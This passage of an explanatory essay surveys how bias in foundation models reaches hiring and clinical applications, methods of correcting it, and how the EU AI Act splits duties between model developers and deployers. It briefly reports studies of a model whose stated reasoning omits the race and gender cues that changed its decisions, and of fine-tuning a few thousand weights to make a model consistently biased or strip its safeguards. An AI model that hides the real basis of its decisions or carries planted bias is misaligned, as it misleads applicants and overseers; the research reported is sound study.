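Bias among human recruiters may be concentrated at some employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues cite an analysis of a field experiment in which 21% of the firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to contact. Suppose human prejudice lowers Black applicants' chances of an interview by ten percentage points at two of ten employers and not at all at the other eight. A shared model that lowers their chances by one point at all ten would halve the total number of lost interviews, but it would leave them no employer that treats them fairly.

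It is uncertain whether real models would bring such an improvement. None of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' study showed the preference for White names that human employers showed in that field experiment. This is encouraging, but the two studies used different applications and jobs. A proper test would compare how a shared model and the recruiters it replaced assess the same applicants, and none of these studies did that.

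A shared algorithm is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one ranking than when they result from many firms' separate choices. In the pymetrics study, the researchers could find the affected positions only because one company held the records for all 156 employers. They could also rerun old applications through hundreds of classifiers, which would be impossible with hiring managers.

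Bias is also easier to correct, since one fix to a foundation model could reach every application that would otherwise inherit the bias, but a harmful change can spread just as widely. If post-training made a popular model less favourable to older applicants, every employer that adopted the new version could start to disadvantage them at about the same time, without changing its own prompt or cut-off.

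## At which stage can inherited bias be corrected?

Correcting a foundation model requires access to it. Its developers can change the corpus, the post-training and the weights, while the logistics company can change its prompt and its own procedure.

### Changing the corpus

The gender-reversed sentences that lowered bias in Trhlik and colleagues' small model are an example of counterfactual data augmentation, the usual way to rebalance a corpus. But swapping gendered words mechanically can produce sentences that nobody would write, such as one about a man's pregnancy. Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, warn that training on such text can weaken a model's language ability. They had a large language model write a fuller context for the swapped words, and fine-tuning on the resulting text reduced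 gender bias without that loss.

Trhlik and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the corpus, changing references to race and gender at random. This reduced bias more than the swapped copies did and slightly improved the model's language scores, perhaps because the new sentences were more varied.

The researchers then deleted the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful, which significantly reduced bias and slightly reduced language ability. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences reduced language ability just as much but reduced bias less, so the toxic content itself must have contributed to the bias. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting model may have added its own biases.

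These experiments used a very small model, and Yahia and colleagues got inconsistent results with larger ones. Deleting text can also remove a group's own writing, as C4's blocklist did. A better corpus doesn't help existing models unless the developer retrains them.

### Changing post-training

A developer can also train a finished model to prefer less biased answers. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, direct preference optimization. The developer collects pairs of answers, one more biased than the other. Training makes the less biased answer more probable and the more biased one less probable, and a penalty limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

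This kind of training may overshoot, which is one explanation for newer models' preference for women and Black applicants. It may also change a model's decisions without removing the information behind them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was common among either Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups equally often, but the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew through almost all its layers.

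The researchers then added this difference to the activations for individual applications. At the right layer and strength, this reversed nearly all the decisions they tried to change. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction differed between Gemma and Qwen2.5.

Tripathy and Buckmann had multiplied the difference by at least five, a larger change than any real name would produce. The experiment therefore shows that race information could change the model's decisions, but not that it does so in normal use. Fine-tuning is a more practical worry, because changing fewer than 6,000 weights in a single layer was enough to make the model consistently biased. They did this deliberately, but they cite earlier work in which fine-tuning for another purpose accidentally removed a model's safeguards. The clinic company could likewise undo a developer's correction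 by fine-tuning the model, without noticing.

### Editing the activations

If a model represents race or gender internally, one can try to remove that information while the model is running. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did so in four steps, shown here for race:

1. They gave the model short invented cases, such as hiring and credit decisions, in which the person was either Black or White, and recorded the activations at every layer.
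2. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They divided each number in the result by how much it normally varies, then scaled the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction *u* along which the two groups differ.
3. They measured where each group's average lies along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

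*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*.

Here *v* · *u* is the activation's position along *u*. If the groups' averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an activation at 2.8 down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 up by 0.9, so both end at 2. It doesn't change the activation's components at right angles to *u*. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender, at every token and in every layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

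The researchers tested the method on hiring prompts made more realistic. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the models interviewed Black and White candidates at nearly the same rate. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When these details described Meta, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also came to favour women over men, though generally by less. Removing Meta's statements about diversity from the prompt made little difference.

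Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

In the four open models that Karvonen and Marks edited, the gap fell to less than 1 point in most tests and never exceeded 2.5 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College, although they had derived the direction from other clues. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, the edited models lost between 0.1 points (Mistral Small) and 3.7 points (Gemma 3 12B). Of the corrections to hiring decisions described here, this edit had the strongest results, but the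 tests covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts typically lacked a detailed job description.

Other attempts to edit models have gone worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models with up to 7 billion weights and tested them on StereoSet. Each method targeted one kind of bias at a time:

| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
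|---|---|
| Changing some of the weights | 72.5% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 45.0% |
| Removing a bias direction from the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Removing it from one layer | 35.0% |

A method that moved scores up or down at random would succeed about half the time, and changing the weights was the only method that clearly did better. That method's training examples also came from StereoSet, which may have helped it. Chand and colleagues also used a score that combines bias with the ability to tell sensible sentences from irrelevant ones. This score improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of cases, but got significantly worse for other kinds of bias in 31.5% of checks. Some of this damage may be lost language ability rather than new prejudice, and the results for religion rest on 78 examples. A developer who corrects gender bias should still check whether bias about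 race or religion has changed.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. Karvonen and Marks measured interview decisions, edited every layer, and moved activations to a midpoint, whereas Chand and colleagues removed the bias direction completely.

### Changing the prompt

Asking a model to be fair is the cheapest correction. Sivakumar and colleagues tried several versions on the sentences about occupations and pronouns. These are some of their results for Llama 3 8B, where the correlation compares the bias across occupations with the model's intrinsic bias:

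| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first, then with the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| State that all workers in an occupation defy its stereotype | 18.1 | −0.62 |
| State that most of them do | 9.3 | −0.47 |

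The placeholders worked well on this model, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three. Telling the models that, say, all flutists are men reversed the pattern of bias in three models but not in Falcon. It also lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on unambiguous sentences that fitted a stereotype from 98% to 80%. Sivakumar and colleagues concluded that no method they tried reduced bias transfer consistently across models, tasks and groups. A company that wants to use one of these prompts therefore has to measure the effect on its own model.

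Instructions have also done little to reduce bias in hiring tests. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format under male and female names. The résumés scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale under female names. Telling the models to disregard the name and gender did not meaningfully reduce the gap overall. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that its changes to the prompt were ineffective. Most of the models it tested rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them.

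### Changing the application

If a model reacts to names, a company can remove them from résumés before running the model. Public-sector employers already do this for human recruiters, according to *Beyond the Name* (2026). When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder, nearly all the advantage for women disappeared. But GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the cases, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

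Résumés can signal a candidate's ethnicity and gender even without a name. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering typical of different groups. The 18 models they tested tended to favour the details associated with Chinese and White men. Asking the models for an explanation did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increased it.

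To find out which résumé details revealed applicants' ethnicity and gender, Tan and colleagues removed them one category at a time. With all the details present, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity. Removing everything except languages made little difference, but removing languages too cut the score to 0.13. Hobbies and activities were the main clues to gender. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so many real résumés will reveal less. But a company can't always remove such details, because a language may be a qualification for the job.

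A company can also move its cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, but the logistics company's model scores every woman one point too low:

| Cut-off | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for everyone | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 6 for everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.71 |
| 7 for men, 6 for women | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

Lowering the cut-off for everyone helps only a little and adds 40 interviews. Separate cut-offs remove the gap, but they would probably be illegal in the United States, where the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. To set them, the company would also need to know the size of the model's error, which may vary between jobs.

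Monitoring interview rates can reveal a problem whatever its cause, but doesn't correct it. A badly designed test can also find a gap that isn't there. In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* found that forcing a model to choose between two candidates produced an impact ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. The format and the order of the candidates caused this gap, rather than genuine bias. A company that used such a test before and after a correction could easily misjudge whether the correction had worked.

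### When ignoring a group is the mistake

Most of these corrections aim to make a model treat everyone identically. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this is sometimes wrong, and they call the ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. For example, a synagogue may in some cases hire only Jews for a post, and the US military draft has applied only to men. A shop that bans headwear can turn away an applicant who insists on wearing a baseball cap, but may have to make an exception for a hijab.

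They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes in 200 of the others. It then gets two scores:

difference awareness = 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6

contextual awareness = 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75.

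The second score matters because a model could do well on the first by always treating groups differently.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the usual fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on those by Wang and colleagues. The researchers then added four kinds of anti-bias instruction to the prompts of three larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation now said that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness made models distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

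Half of the question sets concern facts and law. The others depend on contested values, such as whether employers should try to recruit more Black people into certain occupations, so a low score on those may reflect disagreement rather than a mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used only the value-based sets. They had models decide whether the situation called for different treatment before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They argue that models often have this ability but default to equal treatment because it is simpler.

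The questions don't cover medicine, where ignoring a patient's group can be dangerous. The World Health Organization's thresholds classify a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre as anaemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant. If a developer removed gender from the shared model's activations, the logistics company might get fairer scores, but the clinics' summaries might no longer flag the man's result. Some corrections therefore have to wait until someone knows how the model will be used.

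### Who can make each correction

The options depend on whether the company can download the model's weights or only send requests to the developer's servers:

| Correction | Developer | Company with the weights | Company without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Yes | No | No |
| Further training | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer offers it |
| Activations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompt | Partly, through default instructions | Yes | Yes |
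| Names, cut-offs, monitoring | No | Yes | Yes |

Companies without access to a model's weights can't use the method that worked best for Karvonen and Marks, who tested it only on models with public weights. If the logistics company uses a model on the developer's servers, it can hide applicants' names and check its interview rates, but it has to rely on the developer for any change to the model itself. The developer doesn't see whom the company interviews.

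### What a successful correction proves

A bias can be corrected at a different stage from the one where it began, because a correction only has to interrupt it somewhere between the corpus and the decision. In the Japanese test, hiding names removed almost the whole gap in scores. The résumés were otherwise identical and the names were irrelevant to ability, so the gap came from what the models had learned about names and not from the company's procedure, even though the company could fix it.

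Baksi and colleagues at Wells Fargo reduced bias by deleting gendered words from the biographies used for fine-tuning, but the same caution applies. Their result shows that the model relied on those words, but not whether it had learned to do so from the biographies or in pretraining. Distinguishing the two required the test with random weights.

A fix inside the model is no better evidence of where a bias came from. Karvonen and Marks's edit works on whatever the model has learned about race, whether it learned that from the corpus or in post-training. In their tests, the edit removed a preference for Black and female candidates, the opposite of the bias one would expect a model to copy from a history of discrimination against them.

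A failed correction can also mislead about where a bias came from. Steed and colleagues' program still treated the word "gay" as toxic after they deleted the comments that mentioned it, yet those comments alone would have been enough to teach the program that bias.

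## Does the harm originate in the model or in the application?

The case for placing the risk at the foundation model rests on four premises:

1. The bias is in the foundation model before anyone adapts it.
2. It survives adaptation.
3. One model reaches many applications.
4. The companies that build those applications can neither inspect the bias nor remove it.

The argument is that if all four are true, the harm originates in the model and the applications only pass it on. Bommasani and colleagues made most of this argument in 2021, when they wrote that adapted models blindly inherit any flaw in the foundation model. In *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024) named the idea "catastrophic inheritance" and gave it a formula.

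### How well the premises hold up

Models pick up stereotyped associations early in pretraining, which is strong evidence that they are biased before adaptation. But a model's bias need not come from its pretraining data. Post-training may have overcorrected newer models, as Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* also suggests, and left them favouring women and Black applicants.

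Whether a bias survives adaptation depends on how the model is adapted. Prompting leaves the pattern of gender bias across occupations almost intact, though the size of the bias can change a great deal. When a company fine-tunes a model, its own data can produce the same bias even if the model starts with random weights.

One model can reach many applications, but those applications can still make different mistakes, so they may not all harm the same people. IBM's *Data bias risk for AI* (2024), an entry in the company's atlas of AI risks, labels data bias "amplified by generative AI". This is more defensible than calling the problem unique to generative AI, since older résumé classifiers could also learn from biased records. IBM's description also covers fine-tuning data, which the company building an application often chooses itself.

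The premise about inspection and removal is partly true. The logistics company can't see the corpus or change the model, but it can test for a bias and block some of its effects. Chen and colleagues think web-scale corpora are too large and complex for anyone to find and remove every biased sample. If so, the developer is better placed than its customers to address the bias but can't fully remove it either.

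Together the premises make a good case that many biases begin in the model. To show that the harm begins there too, one would still have to show that the application contributes little to it.

### A formula with three inputs

Chen and colleagues use the term "catastrophic inheritance" for the serious damage that flaws in pretraining data cause in later uses. The term covers much more than discrimination, including leaks of private data and security holes. Two of their examples involve unequal treatment. When an MIT student asked an AI tool to make her portrait look more professional, it gave her lighter skin and blue eyes. GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions fell by about 18% when the questions were not in English, which would matter to the clinic company.

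In words, their formula is

harm = *g*(application's data, foundation model, adaptation method),

where the foundation model is itself a function of the pretraining data, the model's design and the way the developer trained it. Chen and colleagues do not say what *g* looks like, and they acknowledge that nobody yet understands how flaws in pretraining data affect later tasks.

Despite the word "inheritance", this formula doesn't place the harm in the model. The result could depend almost entirely on one input or on a particular combination of inputs. One of the paper's examples starts with adaptation, where fine-tuning a model on as few as ten examples, even harmless ones, can weaken its safety training.

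### Harmless in one use, unlawful in another

One objection is that whether a bias does harm depends on the application, and information about gender is the clearest example. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a lender may want to exclude gender from its decisions, but someone who asks a model to help with an email about a situation at work may need it to understand how gender affected that situation. Removing information about gender from the shared model would help the lender but hurt the person writing the email.

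This objection is stronger for associations than for errors. It is hard to think of an application that benefits when a model misunderstands African American English or gets more medical questions wrong in a patient's own language. Such errors are faults in the model whatever the application, although the application still determines how much harm they do.

### Do general tests predict bias in realistic tasks?

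If most of the harm came from the model, a general bias test should help a company choose the model that will be least biased in its application. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Bias in Language Models*. They began with a typical short test covering 40 occupations, in which a model continues a phrase such as "accountant is" and the researchers compare the probabilities of male words like "he" and female words like "she".

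They then had the models write longer texts about people in the same occupations: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary customers for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. They call such tests RUTEd, for "realistic use and tangible effects". For each task and occupation, they generated at least 30 texts per model and counted how many were about men and how many about women.

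The three measures are neutrality, the average distance from an equal split; skew, the overall lean towards men; and stereotype, the lean towards whichever sex holds most of the jobs in an occupation. Half the occupations were mostly male and half mostly female, so a model that always chose the majority sex would score 1, the maximum, on neutrality and stereotype, but 0 on skew.

The table gives the rank correlation between the short test and each realistic task across seven models, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM:

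| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Customer profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the short test failed to identify the model that was least biased in the realistic task. The realistic tasks hardly predicted one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 when the team added two more models.

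But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also covers only gender and occupations, and Lum and colleagues say that nobody has validated their tasks as realistic.

A correlation across models depends on how they rank against each other. All seven could write stereotyped stories, customer profiles and exercises, and the correlations could still be zero if a different model came out worst each time. The results are a good reason not to choose a model for résumé screening by its score on a general test, but they don't show that the bias in the stories came from anywhere other than the models.

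### No single standard of fairness

Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair across all its uses. A standard such as equal selection rates applies to a particular decision about a particular population. Suppose a model recommends every applicant with two years' experience of night shifts. In one region, half the men and half the women have that experience, so the model recommends both at the same rate. In another, 60% of the men and 30% of the women have it, so the same model recommends women at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5.

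Fairness also doesn't "compose", as Anthis and colleagues put it, meaning that two fair systems can form an unfair one. Say the logistics company uses two screeners in a row, and each passes half the men and half the women. If the same men pass both, while the women's two results are unrelated, 50% of men and 25% of women get an interview. An audit of either screener alone would find no disparity between men and women.

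Bias can also arise when models interact. *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (2024) reports that groups of communicating models developed strong collective biases even when each model seemed unbiased by itself. These biases concerned which convention the group settled on, not how people were treated.

Even if no model can be fair in every use, some models can be less biased than others, and a developer can still remove faults that are bad in nearly every use. Anthis and colleagues also note that they have not worked out their argument mathematically, and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problem.

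### What applications add

An application can add bias through its data, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, or through its instructions. According to *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), giving a model a social identity can worsen or reduce its existing biases, depending on the identity. A company that tells its screener to act as a particular kind of manager may therefore change how the screener treats applicants.

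Users mostly pass on a bias that is already in the system. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. But the people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment usually followed the biased recommendations.

### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

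A model can also form a bias while it is in use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game from psychology in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago that appeared at the ICML conference in July 2026. The model advises the mayor of a fictional city and fills 40 vacancies, one after another, for jobs such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. Each vacancy has one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The model's goal is to make as many successful hires as possible, and after every choice it is told whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

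If the first Tufa doctor does well, the model has little reason to try anyone else, so it hires another Tufa, who will probably succeed too. It never gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well.

The researchers divided the jobs into four types, by how much competence and warmth people associate with them, and calculated

stratification = 2 − average entropy of each group's jobs.

The entropy is 2 bits if a group's hires are split equally among the four types and 0 if they are all of one type, so complete segregation scores 2.

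| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average for the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

(Random assignment scores above 0 because a handful of hires rarely divides evenly.)

The paper lists 16 models, although Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, gives the number as 15. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored over eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, which puts Haiku at about the level of random assignment. Models that did better on BBQ, a question-answering test whose results developers publish, tended to segregate the groups more.

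The stereotypes weren't useful either. In another version, each group really was best at one type of job, with a success rate of 90% compared with 75% to 85% for the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26.3% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

This bias can't come from prejudice in the corpus, because the researchers invented the groups, but a model might still prefer a group for the sound of its name or its place in the list. To check, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed from one run of the game to the next. If a model confined every group to one type of job and chose the types at random each time, this measure would average 0.75, because a group would get a different type three times out of four. The models averaged 0.52 and the human participants 0.47. Wu and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes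 came from the feedback within each run.

That seems right for most of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4 is a likely exception. When it answered directly, it segregated the groups almost completely yet scored only 0.30 on this measure. It must often have given the same group the same type of job, so it probably started with some preference.

The setting had a large effect. When the researchers added a reward for diverse hiring, almost every leading model except Gemini segregated the groups less than random assignment would. Appeals to fairness helped much less. In a version about resettling refugees, telling the models each person's age and education lowered stratification by 0.70 on average, while telling them hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A reward for diversity does not reduce the number of successes when all groups are equally good at everything, but Wu and colleagues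 note that it can when they are not.

The model contributes a tendency to generalise from a few cases, and the application contributes memory, feedback and a goal. Chance largely decides which group gets which reputation. The logistics company's screener reads each résumé separately and receives no information about how hires turn out, so it can't develop a bias this way. If the company gave it a running record of past hires and their performance, it could develop one, although the feedback would arrive over months instead of immediately.

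### Swapping one part at a time

To find out what a harm depends on, a company can keep its application fixed and change the model, then keep the model fixed and change the application. Suppose model A marks applicants down for career breaks and model B does not. The logistics company tests both models with two versions of its application, one that shows the dates of each job and one that hides them. It runs the same 20,000 men's and 20,000 women's applications through all four combinations. These invented figures are the men's interview rate minus the women's, in percentage points:

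| | Dates shown | Dates hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 |

If model A had produced a gap of 8 points in both versions and model B in neither, the harm would depend on the model. If both models had produced the gap whenever the dates were visible, it would depend on the application. Here only the combination does harm:

interaction = 8 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 8.

Changing the model removes the entire 8-point gap, and so does hiding the dates. If each part were blamed for the harm that disappears when it changes, the total would be 16 points, twice the actual gap, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the gap is the model's fault.

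Real harms can arise this way. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. An applicant can therefore be disadvantaged because their writing tool doesn't match the employer's screener, even if neither tool is biased against any group. This disadvantage becomes a form of discrimination if, for example, older applicants use the matching tool less often. In the hiring game, the most extreme segregation likewise required both a newer model and a goal that rewarded only successful hires.

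One weakness of the test is that its result depends on the replacement model. Bone and colleagues compared models from ten developers, and most of the models had shifted against older applicants during post-training. If the company swapped one of these for another, the age gap would remain and the company would wrongly blame the application. Trying several models and several versions of the application would be safer. The company also needs a lot of data. Even with 20,000 applications per group, chance can move the interaction by about one point, because it combines four gaps. Swapping whole models also can't show whether a bias came from the corpus or from post-training.

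### Origin, cause, correction and responsibility

The question of where a harm "originates" mixes up several others, and in the example of the career breaks they have different answers.

The origin is where the pattern first arose, which for model A may be text in which people treat a career break as a sign of low commitment. A cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened, and there are at least two: the model's reaction to career breaks and the company's decision to show the dates.

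The best place to make a correction is wherever a change does the most good with the fewest drawbacks. For the logistics company, that is its own application, where it can easily hide the dates. But if 500 companies show dates to model A, one correction by the developer is better than relying on all 500 to discover the problem. That correction is no longer the best choice if the clinics need the same model to detect gaps in a patient's treatment.

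Responsibility depends on what each party knew, what it could have done and what it owed the applicant, so finding where a harm began isn't enough to decide who is responsible. If the logistics company finds the gap and keeps showing the dates, it bears responsibility for the harm even though it began in someone else's training data.

Anthis and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose model can be fair, but they still hold developers responsible for supporting those who use and test their models. They also want companies that deploy models to share information about how people actually use them. Bommasani and colleagues add that information must reach the developer, who can learn whether a correction to the model reduced harm only by looking at its applications. People harmed by an application also need a way to hold the model's provider accountable.

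## Who is responsible in law, the model's developer or those who use it?

The European Union's AI Act assigns separate duties to the developer of a foundation model and the company that builds an application with it. The United States has no comparable federal law, so its courts have to use older employment statutes to decide whom a rejected job applicant can sue besides the employer.

### Separate duties for models and systems

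The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Under the Act, an application such as a résumé screener is an AI system.

Suppose the logistics company operates in Europe and builds its screener by prompting a model. The model's developer has the duties of a model provider. The company is both the provider of the system, because it built the screener, and the deployer, because it uses the screener. If it buys a finished screener instead, the vendor is the system's provider and the company is only the deployer.

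The Act classes many AI systems used in employment, education and credit assessment as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to manage their risks, including those to fundamental rights, and Article 10 requires providers to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A program that scores job applicants is high-risk. The clinic company's summary software may not be, unless it legally counts as a medical device.

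Model developers generally have to document their models for regulators and for the companies that build on them. The few developers with the most advanced models have further duties because their models could pose a "systemic risk". Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, they must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer's duty to look for discrimination therefore depends mostly on whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

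### Is discrimination a systemic risk?

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.
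- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it.

If hundreds of employers used a model that undervalued older applicants, the harm could well be significant and widespread. But it might not be specific to advanced capabilities, because word embeddings already contained racial and gender stereotypes in 2016, and a simple classifier can learn to discriminate from a company's own records.

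The Act's preamble, by contrast, links bias to the model itself. According to *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend partly on "model fairness". The recital also lists risks that international approaches have identified, including the ways models can give rise to "harmful bias and discrimination". But a recital only helps to interpret a law and imposes no duties.

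### Discrimination in four versions of the Code

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies, governments and civil society. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act, but one that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties.

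Discrimination lost its place among the mandatory risks in the third draft, four months before the final text:

| Version | Mandatory risks | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | Mandatory, as "large-scale discrimination" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | Mandatory, as "large-scale, illegal discrimination" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 4 | Optional, among other risks "for potential consideration" |
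| Final text, July 2025 | 4 | An example to draw on when listing possible risks |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) had a single line on "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights organisation, objected to both qualifiers. It warned that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, the people whom discrimination law most needs to protect. It also thought "illegal" was too narrow, because nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models.

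The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept both words but added an explanation, which covered models used in high-stakes automated decisions and applications built on a model, "potentially transferring illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems". This puts the argument for placing the risk at the foundation model in legal form. The entry excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression.

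The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed the entry. Its drafters explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the dropped risks serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act, including its rules for systems, and by other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

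### Do other rules address it better?

Within a week, CDT published a detailed reply, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the drafters had read the definition of systemic risk too narrowly, since the Act also ties such risks to a model's reach. A model used in thousands of products can amplify an old problem even if it has no new abilities.

CDT added that some discrimination grows with capability. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. In Wu and colleagues' later hiring game, newer and larger models also segregated the invented groups more. But Gao and colleagues found that newer models did not share GPT-3.5's preference for White-named applicants, so whether discrimination grows with capability may depend on the type of bias.

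CDT's most important objection concerns the rules for systems. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Redesigning a system is unlikely to change the model inside it, so CDT concluded that Article 9 would not cover bias that comes from the model. CDT also argued that Article 10's check for bias has force only when the same company provides both the model and the high-risk system.

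This objection is only partly convincing. The logistics company can't remove a model's reaction to names or career breaks, but it can hide the names and dates from the model. That is a matter of design, and arguably so is choosing a different model. Article 10 also covers the data that a provider uses to test a system, so a company that trains nothing itself still has some data to check. The objection is much stronger for a bias that no reasonable change to the application would remove, such as a poor understanding of some applicants' dialect.

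These articles do not apply to all systems. The Act assesses a system's risk separately from its model's, so an application can use one of the most advanced models and still not count as high-risk. Even when a system is high-risk, only public authorities and some private organisations must assess its effects on fundamental rights.

The other laws the drafters named would rarely help a job applicant. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act applies to companies the Commission has designated as gatekeepers and requires no assessment of fundamental rights. CDT was less dismissive of the GDPR but noted that its application to AI models was still under discussion.

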